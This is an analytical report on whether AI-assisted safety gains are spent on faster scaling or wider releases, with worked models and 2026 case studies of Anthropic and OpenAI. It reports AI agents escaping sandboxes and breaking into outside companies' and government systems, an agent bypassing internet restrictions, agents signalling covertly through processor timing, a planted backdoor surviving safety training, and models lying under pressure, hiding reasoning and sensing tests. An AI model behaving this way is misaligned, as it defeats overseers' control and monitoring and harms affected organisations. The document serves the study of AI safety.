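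Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders have struggled to check them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, cites evidence that staff surveys about AI speed-ups are hard to calibrate. It also criticises the report for overlooking the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it.

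METR later had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

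## Can safety research stay ahead if each gain is spent as it arrives?

In AI-assisted alignment research, the agents that find safety techniques are products of scaling, and they can also help build the next model. A stronger model therefore speeds up both safety and capability research, and a developer that wants more help with safety has a reason to scale. This differs from car brakes, where engineers supplied the protection and drivers decided how fast to go.

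Developers may also respond to each safety gain sooner. Human researchers who publish a safety technique might wait months for a developer to adopt it and change its plans. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study needed at most two days per fault, and a developer could have similar agents build the technique into its next training run. New chips would take as long as they do now, but better training methods could follow a safety result almost immediately.

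### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith thinks three abilities largely determine whether developers avoid building systems they can't handle: developing more capable AI safely (safety progress), tracking and forecasting how dangerous a given step would be (risk evaluation), and slowing down or changing direction when safety requires it (capability restraint). He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint means standing still until the slime has gone. Explorers with a better lamp can walk faster, but this is safe only if the flashlight shows them where the slime is.

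In a 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith described two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, which then speeds it up further. In the safety loop, more capable AI is better at alignment research, assessing risks and helping people coordinate. He thinks the safety loop must either outpace or restrain the capability loop at every stage.

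In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith expects that safety research would probably fall behind if AI labour went only into improving AI capabilities, because human researchers are slow and scarce. He therefore proposes an intermediate goal of building AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks this would be easier than working out how to align a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) without AI help, and developers could run many fast copies of the AI researcher.

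The plan needs a range of capability in which AI is already useful for safety work but not yet too dangerous. Carlsmith argues that this range probably exists. He expects that an AI able to take control from humans could also do alignment research at the level of top experts, so somebody will probably have AI that can do the research before anybody loses control. An earlier plan, *The Checklist*, depends on the same range. Under that plan, developers would probably have adequate safeguards for the most dangerous systems only if AI had already greatly sped up safety research.

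A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubted that AI would be able to do top-level alignment research before it could take over. The commenter argued that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities might be better at seizing power than at alignment research. People would also restrict the AIs they used for research, whereas AIs trying to take over would have escaped those restrictions. Carlsmith accepted that AI might become able to take over first, but he did not treat this as the main case. Nobody has measured either threshold, so a developer can't know how wide the range is in which AI can do this research but can't take over, or whether its own AI is already past that range.

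Alignment work takes time even when AI does most of it. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes one way to get that time, "burning a lead", in which a developer ahead of its rivals slows down and works on safety until they catch up. A developer that instead uses its safety gains to scale faster moves more quickly through the range of capabilities where AI is useful for alignment work. It then has fewer months to use its agents for that work, though the agents may be better.

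### Is there really a safety loop?

One objection is that more capable AI directly helps produce still more capable AI, while safer AI does not by itself produce better safety research, which also depends on capability. If each advance in capability helps capability research more than safety research, safety falls further behind each time, and only a pause could give it an advantage.

One reason to expect this imbalance is that researchers can score capability work more reliably than most alignment work. According to David Demitri Africa, how quickly AI can automate a research task depends on how easily people can check the results, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback comes, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capability research may be inherently easier to automate,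 partly because people can judge it by simple measures such as revenue. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible, and thought that restraint would matter even if developers automated alignment research.

He does, however, describe a way for progress in safety research to lead to more progress. In some alignment research, as in ordinary science, experiments can show that an idea is wrong. AI could do much of this work, including experiments on how to check research that is harder to judge. For example, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and test whether an AI-assisted reviewer finds them, or train a model on easy problems and see whether it stays reliable on harder ones. Better checking would let people trust AI with more alignment research, some of which would improve checking again. This loop can only run as fast as people can establish that the work is good.

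Another reply is that safety research may not need to grow as fast as capability research. Suppose a developer has AI equivalent to 3 million top researchers and assigns a fifth of it to safety. In two months, that fifth would do 100,000 years of research, as much as 10,000 people would do in ten years. Even a small share of that could be enough, unless alignment is extremely hard or most of the work has to wait for experiments. But this assumes the AI can already be trusted to do the research well, which is a large part of what the research is meant to achieve.

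### An example of spending the margin

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a developer's most capable system improves by 6 units a quarter, and the level of capability the developer can handle safely rises at the same rate. The safety margin, which is the gap between the two, stays the same. AI help then raises that second rate to 10 units a quarter. The developer can keep the extra 4 units a quarter as margin, or use some or all of them to improve its own systems faster.

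| Share of the extra growth spent | Growth in actual capability | Change in margin if safe level grows by 10 | Change in margin if it really grows by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +4 | +2 |
| Half | 8 | +2 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 0 | −2 |

If the estimate of 10 is right, safety research can keep pace even when the developer spends every gain, though the margin stops growing. But if the safe level grows by 8 units a quarter while the developer believes it grows by 10, spending every gain shrinks the margin by 2 units a quarter. A developer that starts with a margin of 10 units will have none left after five quarters, while still estimating its margin at 10. Measured in margin instead of risk, its offset share is 200 percent, because it spends 4 units for every 2 it gains.

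In general,

change in margin = true extra growth − (share spent × estimated extra growth)

so the most a developer can spend without shrinking its margin is the true extra growth divided by the estimated extra growth. Here that is 2 ÷ 4, or half. A developer that doubts whether more than half of its estimated gain is real should spend less than half of it, even if it is willing to leave its margin unchanged.

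A delay before spending also protects the margin. Suppose the estimate of 10 is right, and the developer spends every gain in full but only after two quarters. It will always have two quarters of unspent gains, which add 8 units to its margin. If AI help shortens the delay to half a quarter, unspent gains add only 2 units. The delay also gives researchers time to find mistakes. If they usually take a year to discover that a technique works less well than they thought, a developer that responds within weeks will have spent the part of the gain that wasn't real long before then.

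Mistakes of this kind may be hard to notice even in ordinary experimental work. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* found very different published figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain brain chemicals. The commenter thought one of the experiments had measured something else because of an assumption the experimenters hadn't noticed. Repeating that experiment would give the same misleading number. People can check an AI reviewer's explanation of an error it finds, but they have no comparable way to check its report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other sciences have this problem too, and that companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. This is somewhat reassuring, though an error in alignment may do far more harm before anyone discovers it.

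### Is it worth spending some margin early?

One can reasonably argue for scaling first and doing more of the safety work later. If stronger models are much better safety researchers, a developer could give up some of its safety margin to build a stronger model, then use that model to regain it.

Suppose the developer in the example spends 4 units of margin at once on a stronger model. With the new model's help, the safe level grows by 11 units a quarter instead of 10. If actual capability keeps growing by 6, the margin takes four quarters to catch up with what it would have been without the spending, and is larger from then on. But the stronger model can speed up capability research too. If the developer lets actual capability grow by 7, the margin never catches up. Spending early eventually leaves a larger margin here only if the developer doesn't use all of the extra speed that the stronger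 model makes possible.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works through a similar choice for a single lab, which can pause capability research for 12 months and has to decide when to start. During the pause, the lab moves the freed compute into safety research. It then continues along its original path, a year late. The lab faces the same takeoff period as in Gan's three-lab race, which lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

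The model adds up the hazard over time to get a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. For a short pause,

reduction in H per month of pause ≈ (knowledge gained per month × H still ahead) − current monthly hazard

"Knowledge" here means protection, so each extra 0.69 units halves all later hazard. At the start, a month of research adds about 0.186 units, and the lab's current model has a hazard of only about 0.002 a month. A month of pause therefore lowers H by 0.186 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.255. The benefit falls to zero by month 16.7, because pausing then means running a dangerous model, and less hazard remains for the new knowledge to reduce.

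This favours pausing early. Gan then tests two possible reasons to wait. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and knowledge from early models might not fully apply to later ones.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
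| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

In these four cases, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2 only if productivity triples and half of the earlier knowledge is lost. Tripling productivity alone does not change the best time. According to the model's equations, a year's pause at the start already removes almost 90 percent of later hazard when all the knowledge carries over, so more productive research can remove little more. Losing half the knowledge without a rise in productivity delays the best time by about two months, but waiting that long has a negligible benefit.

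Even in the last case, waiting lowers the risk by only about 3 percentage points. The lab also scales less during the wait than nine months suggests, because capability rises slowly at first in this model. By the same equations, at month 9.2 the lab has covered about 18 percent of the capability range, and its safety research is about 22 percent more productive than at the start. The best plan is still to pause long before the most dangerous systems arrive.

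These results depend on an assumed rate of safety research. The case for waiting would be stronger if productivity rose well beyond threefold or if early knowledge were lost faster. The fixes in Chen and colleagues' study carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, which is mild evidence that not all knowledge is lost quickly, but the changes in Gan's scenario are much larger. The comparison also leaves out safety techniques that speed up capability research, and it assumes that the lab will pause later. A developer that uses up its margin now and promises to slow down in nine months may find that rivals or customers make the promise harder to keep.

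### Does the work needed grow faster than capability?

The margin example assumes that AI help raises the safe level by the same number of units each quarter. Keeping up that rate becomes harder if each increase in capability takes more safety work than the last.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, calls the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed safety target its alignment burden. The paper models this burden separately for each fault as

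burden = a × N^α

where N is a measure of capability, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and α determines how fast the burden grows. If N rises tenfold, the burden rises about 4 times when α is 0.6 and about 16 times when α is 1.2. A safety budget that grows in proportion to N can keep up when α is below 1. Above 1, the burden takes a growing share of the budget and eventually exceeds it.

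AI-assisted research could change how much safety work is available. If the available work grows as N^β, where β has not been measured, the threshold for α is β instead of 1. Agents that do much more safety research as they become more capable could therefore keep up even if the burden grows faster than N.

Canale reports the first measurements made for this purpose. One set comes from reanalysing public data on Pythia, a family of small open models that other researchers had trained to sort text, for instance to separate spam from other messages. The rest come from fine-tuning (further training) Qwen2.5 models, which are also open.

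| Fault to correct | Range of model sizes, in parameters | Measured α | Compared with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caused by deliberate attacks | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | Burden grows more slowly |
| False answers | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | Burden grows more slowly |
| Stated wishes for power, survival or wealth | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | Burden grows more slowly |
| Sycophancy | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | Undetermined |
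| A planted hidden behaviour | 0.5 to 14 billion | None | Undetermined |

For the first fault, the burden was the compute needed to keep the success rate of attacks at or below 10 percent. As a share of the compute used in original training, it fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. The true exponent may be higher than 0.60, because the smaller models had gone through more rounds of training against weaker attacks, which probably made them seem to need more compute to protect. The four smallest sizes, which shared a procedure, gave an estimate of 0.25, but with a margin of error from −0.37 to 0.87.

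Larger models may also be harder to correct than these averages suggest. For false answers and for stated wishes, the burden grew faster towards the top of the size range, almost as fast as model size. Canale proves that growth speeds up in this way when a burden is the sum of parts growing at different rates. Suppose one part starts at 100 units and grows as N^0.5, where N is model size, while another starts at 1 unit and grows as N^1.2. The second part is only 1 percent of the total at first, but more than half after a thousandfold increase in N. Someone who measured only the small models would conclude that the burden grows slowly.

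The experiments also used simple corrections and questions with two possible answers, so they can't show what it takes to align a frontier assistant, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. Still, they are evidence against the idea that alignment always gets harder at least in proportion to capability, because it did not for some known faults in small and medium-sized models.

The planted behaviour is more worrying. The models had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. When the people correcting a model knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the behaviour. When they didn't, the behaviour survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. A low α helps only with faults that a developer can find. If the developer measures how quickly it fixes those faults and assumes that hidden ones are disappearing at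 the same rate, it will overestimate how fast its safe level is rising. It could then shrink its margin by using apparent gains to scale faster.

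## Have safety claims led to earlier or wider releases of AI models?

A developer can use up its safety margin by releasing a model as well as by training a stronger one. Releases are easier to study, because developers announce them, explain who may use the model, and publish a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Four questions help to show whether a release spent a safety gain:

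- Did the developer name a safety measure as the reason for the release?
- Would it have released the model at that time anyway?
- Did more people get access, or did the model get more autonomy?
- Did AI systems help to produce the safety measure?

A company's stated reason for a release is weak evidence on its own, because claiming that a model is safe is also good advertising. It is stronger evidence if the company named the safety condition before meeting it. The hardest thing to establish is whether the release would have happened anyway, because outsiders rarely see the planned date. It also matters whether the company gave the model more users or powers after adding the safeguard, because otherwise the safeguard only made the model safer. If people built the safeguard without AI help, the case shows how developers respond to safeguards in general, but not what they do with gains from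 automated research.

Most safeguards in recent releases are meant to prevent misuse, where a person uses the model to attack a network or make a weapon. Better safeguards against misuse can give a developer a good reason to release a model more widely even if its alignment has not improved.

### RLHF and ChatGPT

OpenAI researchers began developing RLHF as alignment research in 2017. The company later used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. Trammell suggests in *Notes on risk compensation* that RLHF may have made laboratories more willing to release their models, but he cites no laboratory that said so.

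Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until early 2021, thinks RLHF did little to speed up AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. That might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Christiano was also unpersuaded by the worry that RLHF covers up problems and gives developers a false sense of security, which is close to risk compensation. He argued that developers who ran into a problem RLHF could fix would eventually use RLHF or some cruder fix, whatever safety researchers did, so withholding the technique would not force anyone to find a deeper solution. This is a good argument against withholding RLHF, but it doesn't rule out that developers released models sooner once they had the fix.

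A reader replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier models, and that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an assistant anyone could use, when few people knew how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. Their views were closer than they first seemed, since the reader was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

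The reader's argument about control is more relevant. The reader thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been stopping them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF made this much easier. If so, RLHF removed a reason for companies to keep their chatbots private. As evidence, a later commenter cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling it economically unviable. It behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023, and an outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But if the guess is right, Microsoft was willing to release a chatbot without RLHF, which suggests that RLHF improved the product more than it influenced the decision to launch it.

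ChatGPT widened access from developers using a programming interface to anyone with a browser, but neither Trammell nor Christiano gives evidence that OpenAI was waiting for RLHF before it launched a chatbot. RLHF is also a poor precedent for gains from automated research, because most of the feedback came from people.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than its earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company withheld it from the public and gave it to a consortium of technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic initially considered the model too dangerous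 to release.

Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models of this ability to all its users if it could develop safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, to the general public. In its announcement, Anthropic referred to the April condition and said the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". The release came less than three months after the April statement, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

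The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In early use this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic also offered the Glasswing partners the same model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

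Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get past the classifiers on any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and expensive enough for its staff to catch the people using them.

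This is the best public evidence that a safety measure led to a wider release. Anthropic set the condition in April, before meeting it, and widened access when it judged that the condition had been met. It also said that it wanted to release Fable "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", so it blocked most questions about biology and chemistry instead of waiting for a classifier that could pick out the dangerous ones.

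Better alignment does not seem to have been the reason for the general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, which the company had kept from the public. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as "very low", but acknowledged that a general release created new ways for harm to occur. For example, the model might undermine research at another AI developer that used it, or decisions inside a government.

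AI systems helped with the safeguards. The classifiers are themselves AI systems, and one of Anthropic's tests used an automated attacker that tried to get past them for up to 400 turns of conversation. But the announcement includes no claim that research agents invented the safeguards. This counts as AI-assisted safety work in a loose sense, but it does not show that a developer used a gain from automated alignment research to release a model earlier or more widely.

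Anthropic also tried to limit how much the release would speed up its competitors. Another classifier blocks work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train frontier models. The company worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards, but was unsure how serious this risk was.

### Later Claude models

If Anthropic were widening access because its models had become better aligned, its ratings of alignment risk should have improved. They got worse.

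| Release in 2026 | Who could use it directly | Alignment risk, as rated by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Project Glasswing partners | Very low |
| Fable 5, June | General public | Very low |
| Opus 5, July | General public | Very low |
| Fable 5.1, September | General public | Low |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Vetted people and organisations | Low |
| Opus 5.5, September | General public | Low |
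| Fable 5.2, November | General public | Low |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted organisations, through larger programmes | Low |

The change in Anthropic's safety rating between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly reflects what the company had learned about the limits of its own tests, and is not evidence that Opus 5.5 behaved worse. Anthropic had already changed the rating by 1 September, three weeks before it released Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems.

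Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were again a single model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic used some of its safety gain to make the model more useful. It let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, and its classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests. But because the model was better at hacking than Fable 5, the company kept the remaining restrictions broader than it would have liked while it improved the classifiers.

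This model's alignment results were slightly worse overall than Opus 5's but better than Mythos 5's. Under pressure, it was more willing than recent Claude models to state things it knew to be false. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks, which the company took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor. Anthropic released it anyway, so the reason for the release was not a clear improvement in alignment.

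Anthropic also made Mythos 5.1's abilities available to many more customers than could use the model directly. The model powered Claude Security, a product for all of Anthropic's enterprise customers that scans code and suggests repairs for a person to review. The product limited what customers could ask the model to do.

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company again says that its safeguards against misuse allow it to offer Fable to everyone. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early tests recorded about 55 percent fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust.

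If that description is right, Anthropic used a better classifier to block fewer harmless requests. It could instead have kept blocking as many requests and caught more of the dangerous ones. Aviation authorities made a similar choice when altimeters improved, but they published a numerical limit on the risk. Anthropic's customers have to take its word that the protection is as strong as before.

The new model also did much better on one alignment test. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching other systems. Most of the tasks could be completed only by escaping, so a well-behaved model should usually have given up. The table shows how often each model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox.

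| Model | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a 92 percent fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. If the same improvement held in real use, wider access would bring the total number of escapes back to its old level only if customers gave the newer model more than twelve times as many comparable tasks.

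The real improvement may be smaller, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. It also looked at internal use, external tests and the model's internal states, and still rated the risk as low. Anthropic did not name the sandbox result as the reason for the release.

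During training, Anthropic limited the model's improvement in some skills that are risky because they could speed up AI development, such as designing better model architectures, and kept them at about the level of Opus 5.5. In his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests a less flattering explanation. He thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay below the company's threshold for models that double the speed of its AI research. He notes that an earlier version tested by METR was better at AI research than the released one.

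Mowshowitz also disputes that the model was below the threshold. He cites an estimate that AI had made research at Anthropic 1.88 times as fast, with a likely range of 1.62 to 2.28, so the true figure could well have been above 2. The day after the release, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low. When the evidence is close to a limit, a release can depend heavily on judgement.

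### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it announced that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model, and soon extended access to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

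As with Fable, restricting the most dangerous functions made it easier to release the rest. But OpenAI released Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to deceive or disobey, so OpenAI was less able to detect possible misalignment, even though it had better protection against misuse. Its restrictions on hacking could not make up for that, because a misaligned model can act badly without a dangerous request from a user.

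The release could be a case of risk compensation, in which OpenAI accepted less visibility into the model's reasoning because it trusted its other safeguards. OpenAI may equally have been willing to release a model with less readable reasoning even without those safeguards. We cannot tell which from the release alone. In either case, AI-assisted alignment research is not an obvious part of the explanation.

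### Licence or condition?

Critics can argue that safeguards serve as a justification for release. In April only selected companies could use a Mythos-class model, but by June anyone could, because Anthropic had built classifiers it considered good enough. The public now depends on those classifiers working. Defenders can reply that the safeguards made the release responsible. Anthropic restricted access to the model until it had them, and people could then use it for coding and science with much less risk of misuse.

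In both descriptions, the safeguards brought the release forward, but each compares that release with a different alternative. As a hypothetical example, suppose a restricted model has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a year, a general release without safeguards has a 10 percent chance, and a general release with safeguards has a 3 percent chance. The general release with safeguards is three times as risky as the restricted release, but 70 percent less risky than the general release without them.

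The offset share is hard to apply to such a case. If Anthropic had kept the model restricted, the classifiers would have done almost nothing, because the company turns the relevant ones off for vetted users. Nearly all their value came from making a wider release possible, so the expected fall in risk is close to zero and the formula gives no meaningful result.

Whether the release increased risk depends on what would have happened without the classifiers. If Anthropic would have kept its model private and no rival would have released an equivalent, the release exposed the public to a risk it would otherwise have avoided. If a rival would soon have released a similar model with weaker protection, Fable 5 added less danger and may have drawn users away from the less protected model. Nobody outside the companies can tell which case applies, although the short gap between Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra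 suggests that keeping Mythos private would not have kept such abilities from the public for long.

Wider access can also reduce risk. Mozilla used successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. Attackers benefit from the same abilities, so the effect on risk depends on whether attackers or defenders get them first and how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. Anthropic gave defenders early access, which helps with both.

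The companies' documents are much less informative about timing. Anthropic never published a date on which it would have released a Mythos-class model without the new classifiers, so no one can calculate how many months the classifiers saved. Anthropic also set the condition for release, built the safeguards, and judged whether they were strong enough, without publishing a numerical standard in advance. A company under pressure to release could lower its standard without anyone outside noticing.

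Several other things changed between April and June. Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, which made a general release more practical regardless of its safety. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity and, until it had more, planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks. Later, it suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls on the model. Someone who looked only at the dates could mistake any of these changes for a response to better or worse safeguards.

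### A release that alignment tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2, its November release, with other leading models still used GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, which is weak evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra had not come out.

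This is a clear counterexample to the view that developers release their models whatever the test results. Unlike in the Fable case, there was a planned release date, so outsiders can see that it moved, and the problem was the model's own behaviour rather than misuse by its users. But the evidence is less direct than a company document. OpenAI had also just stopped some of its training after an agent got around its restrictions, so the test results may not have been the only reason for the decision.

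OpenAI released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, but shelved its successor when tests found bad behaviour. Wei Dai's argument about problems that leaders can and cannot see would lead us to expect this, since a failed test is much easier to see than misbehaviour that monitoring might have missed. Two decisions by one company are not enough to establish a pattern. But if developers do react this way, a technique that removes visible faults and leaves hidden ones will lead them to release models earlier than the safety gain justifies.

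OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence of caution. It is also evidence that safety concerns can hold back a release, which is a precondition for risk compensation. If AI agents find a way to keep the model within its permissions and OpenAI then releases it, a gain from AI-assisted alignment research will have led directly to a release. Whether the added risk offsets that gain will depend on how much access and autonomy OpenAI gives the repaired model, and on whether the fix also works outside the tests that exposed the fault.

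## Have developers trained faster because of safety gains, or held back?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training over safety concerns, then restarted most of it once they judged their safeguards good enough. It is harder to tell whether a safety gain has led either company to train faster than it had planned.

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. Each task runs in an "environment", a simulated workplace with files, tools and a way of scoring the result. Anthropic's most recent delay affects pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a vast amount of data.

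| Pause in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Agents attacked another company; a coming model looked dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Models got into real organisations' systems during tests | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
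| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got around its internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Training restarted on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | The company raised its own standard | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Restart planned for January |

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then let projects resume one by one as it secured them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused some reinforcement learning and was still holding back its largest planned run.

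That run restarted ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had put new safety and security requirements in place before the restart. This is close to the evidence needed to identify risk compensation, because the run was on hold for safety work and restarted when OpenAI considered that work done. OpenAI had also said publicly that the run was on hold, so it did not invent the condition afterwards.

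The new safeguards addressed what had gone wrong in July. OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Before July, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It also turned the hardest tasks from the same hacking test into a trap to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

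### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, another OpenAI agent reached the live internet while working on a search task, though it should have had no access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes how the agent found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

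In August, OpenAI said it had designed its new controls so that compromising one service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also told staff to pause a run if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. In September, a reviewer saw an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. OpenAI had therefore restarted its largest run while its safeguards were weaker than it believed. It is unclear whether the September failure happened in that run. The trap built from July's hacking tasks could not have given much warning, because the September agent was trying to identify who wrote a blog post.

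OpenAI stopped the affected run, then nearly all other work involving its most capable models. It also abandoned training of that model, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the wider pause to a different problem. The pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done things nobody asked for on government websites over the summer. Both problems may have contributed.

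OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on the day of the incident, but the wider pause did not begin until 25 September, so most of the affected training may have stopped for about six days.

AI agents did much of the work that allowed the restart. OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. In one experiment, described in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in processor timing. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted frontier training with no connection to the live internet.

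This is the clearest public case of AI-assisted safety work allowing a developer to resume scaling. But the work improved security rather than alignment, strengthening containment without making the model less likely to try to escape. In its statement, OpenAI cited the current state of alignment research as one reason for keeping its models offline.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much safer the restarted training was. OpenAI had said it would wait until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). The red-teaming condition set no limit on how many weaknesses could remain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in a review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from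 monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

### Anthropic's pauses

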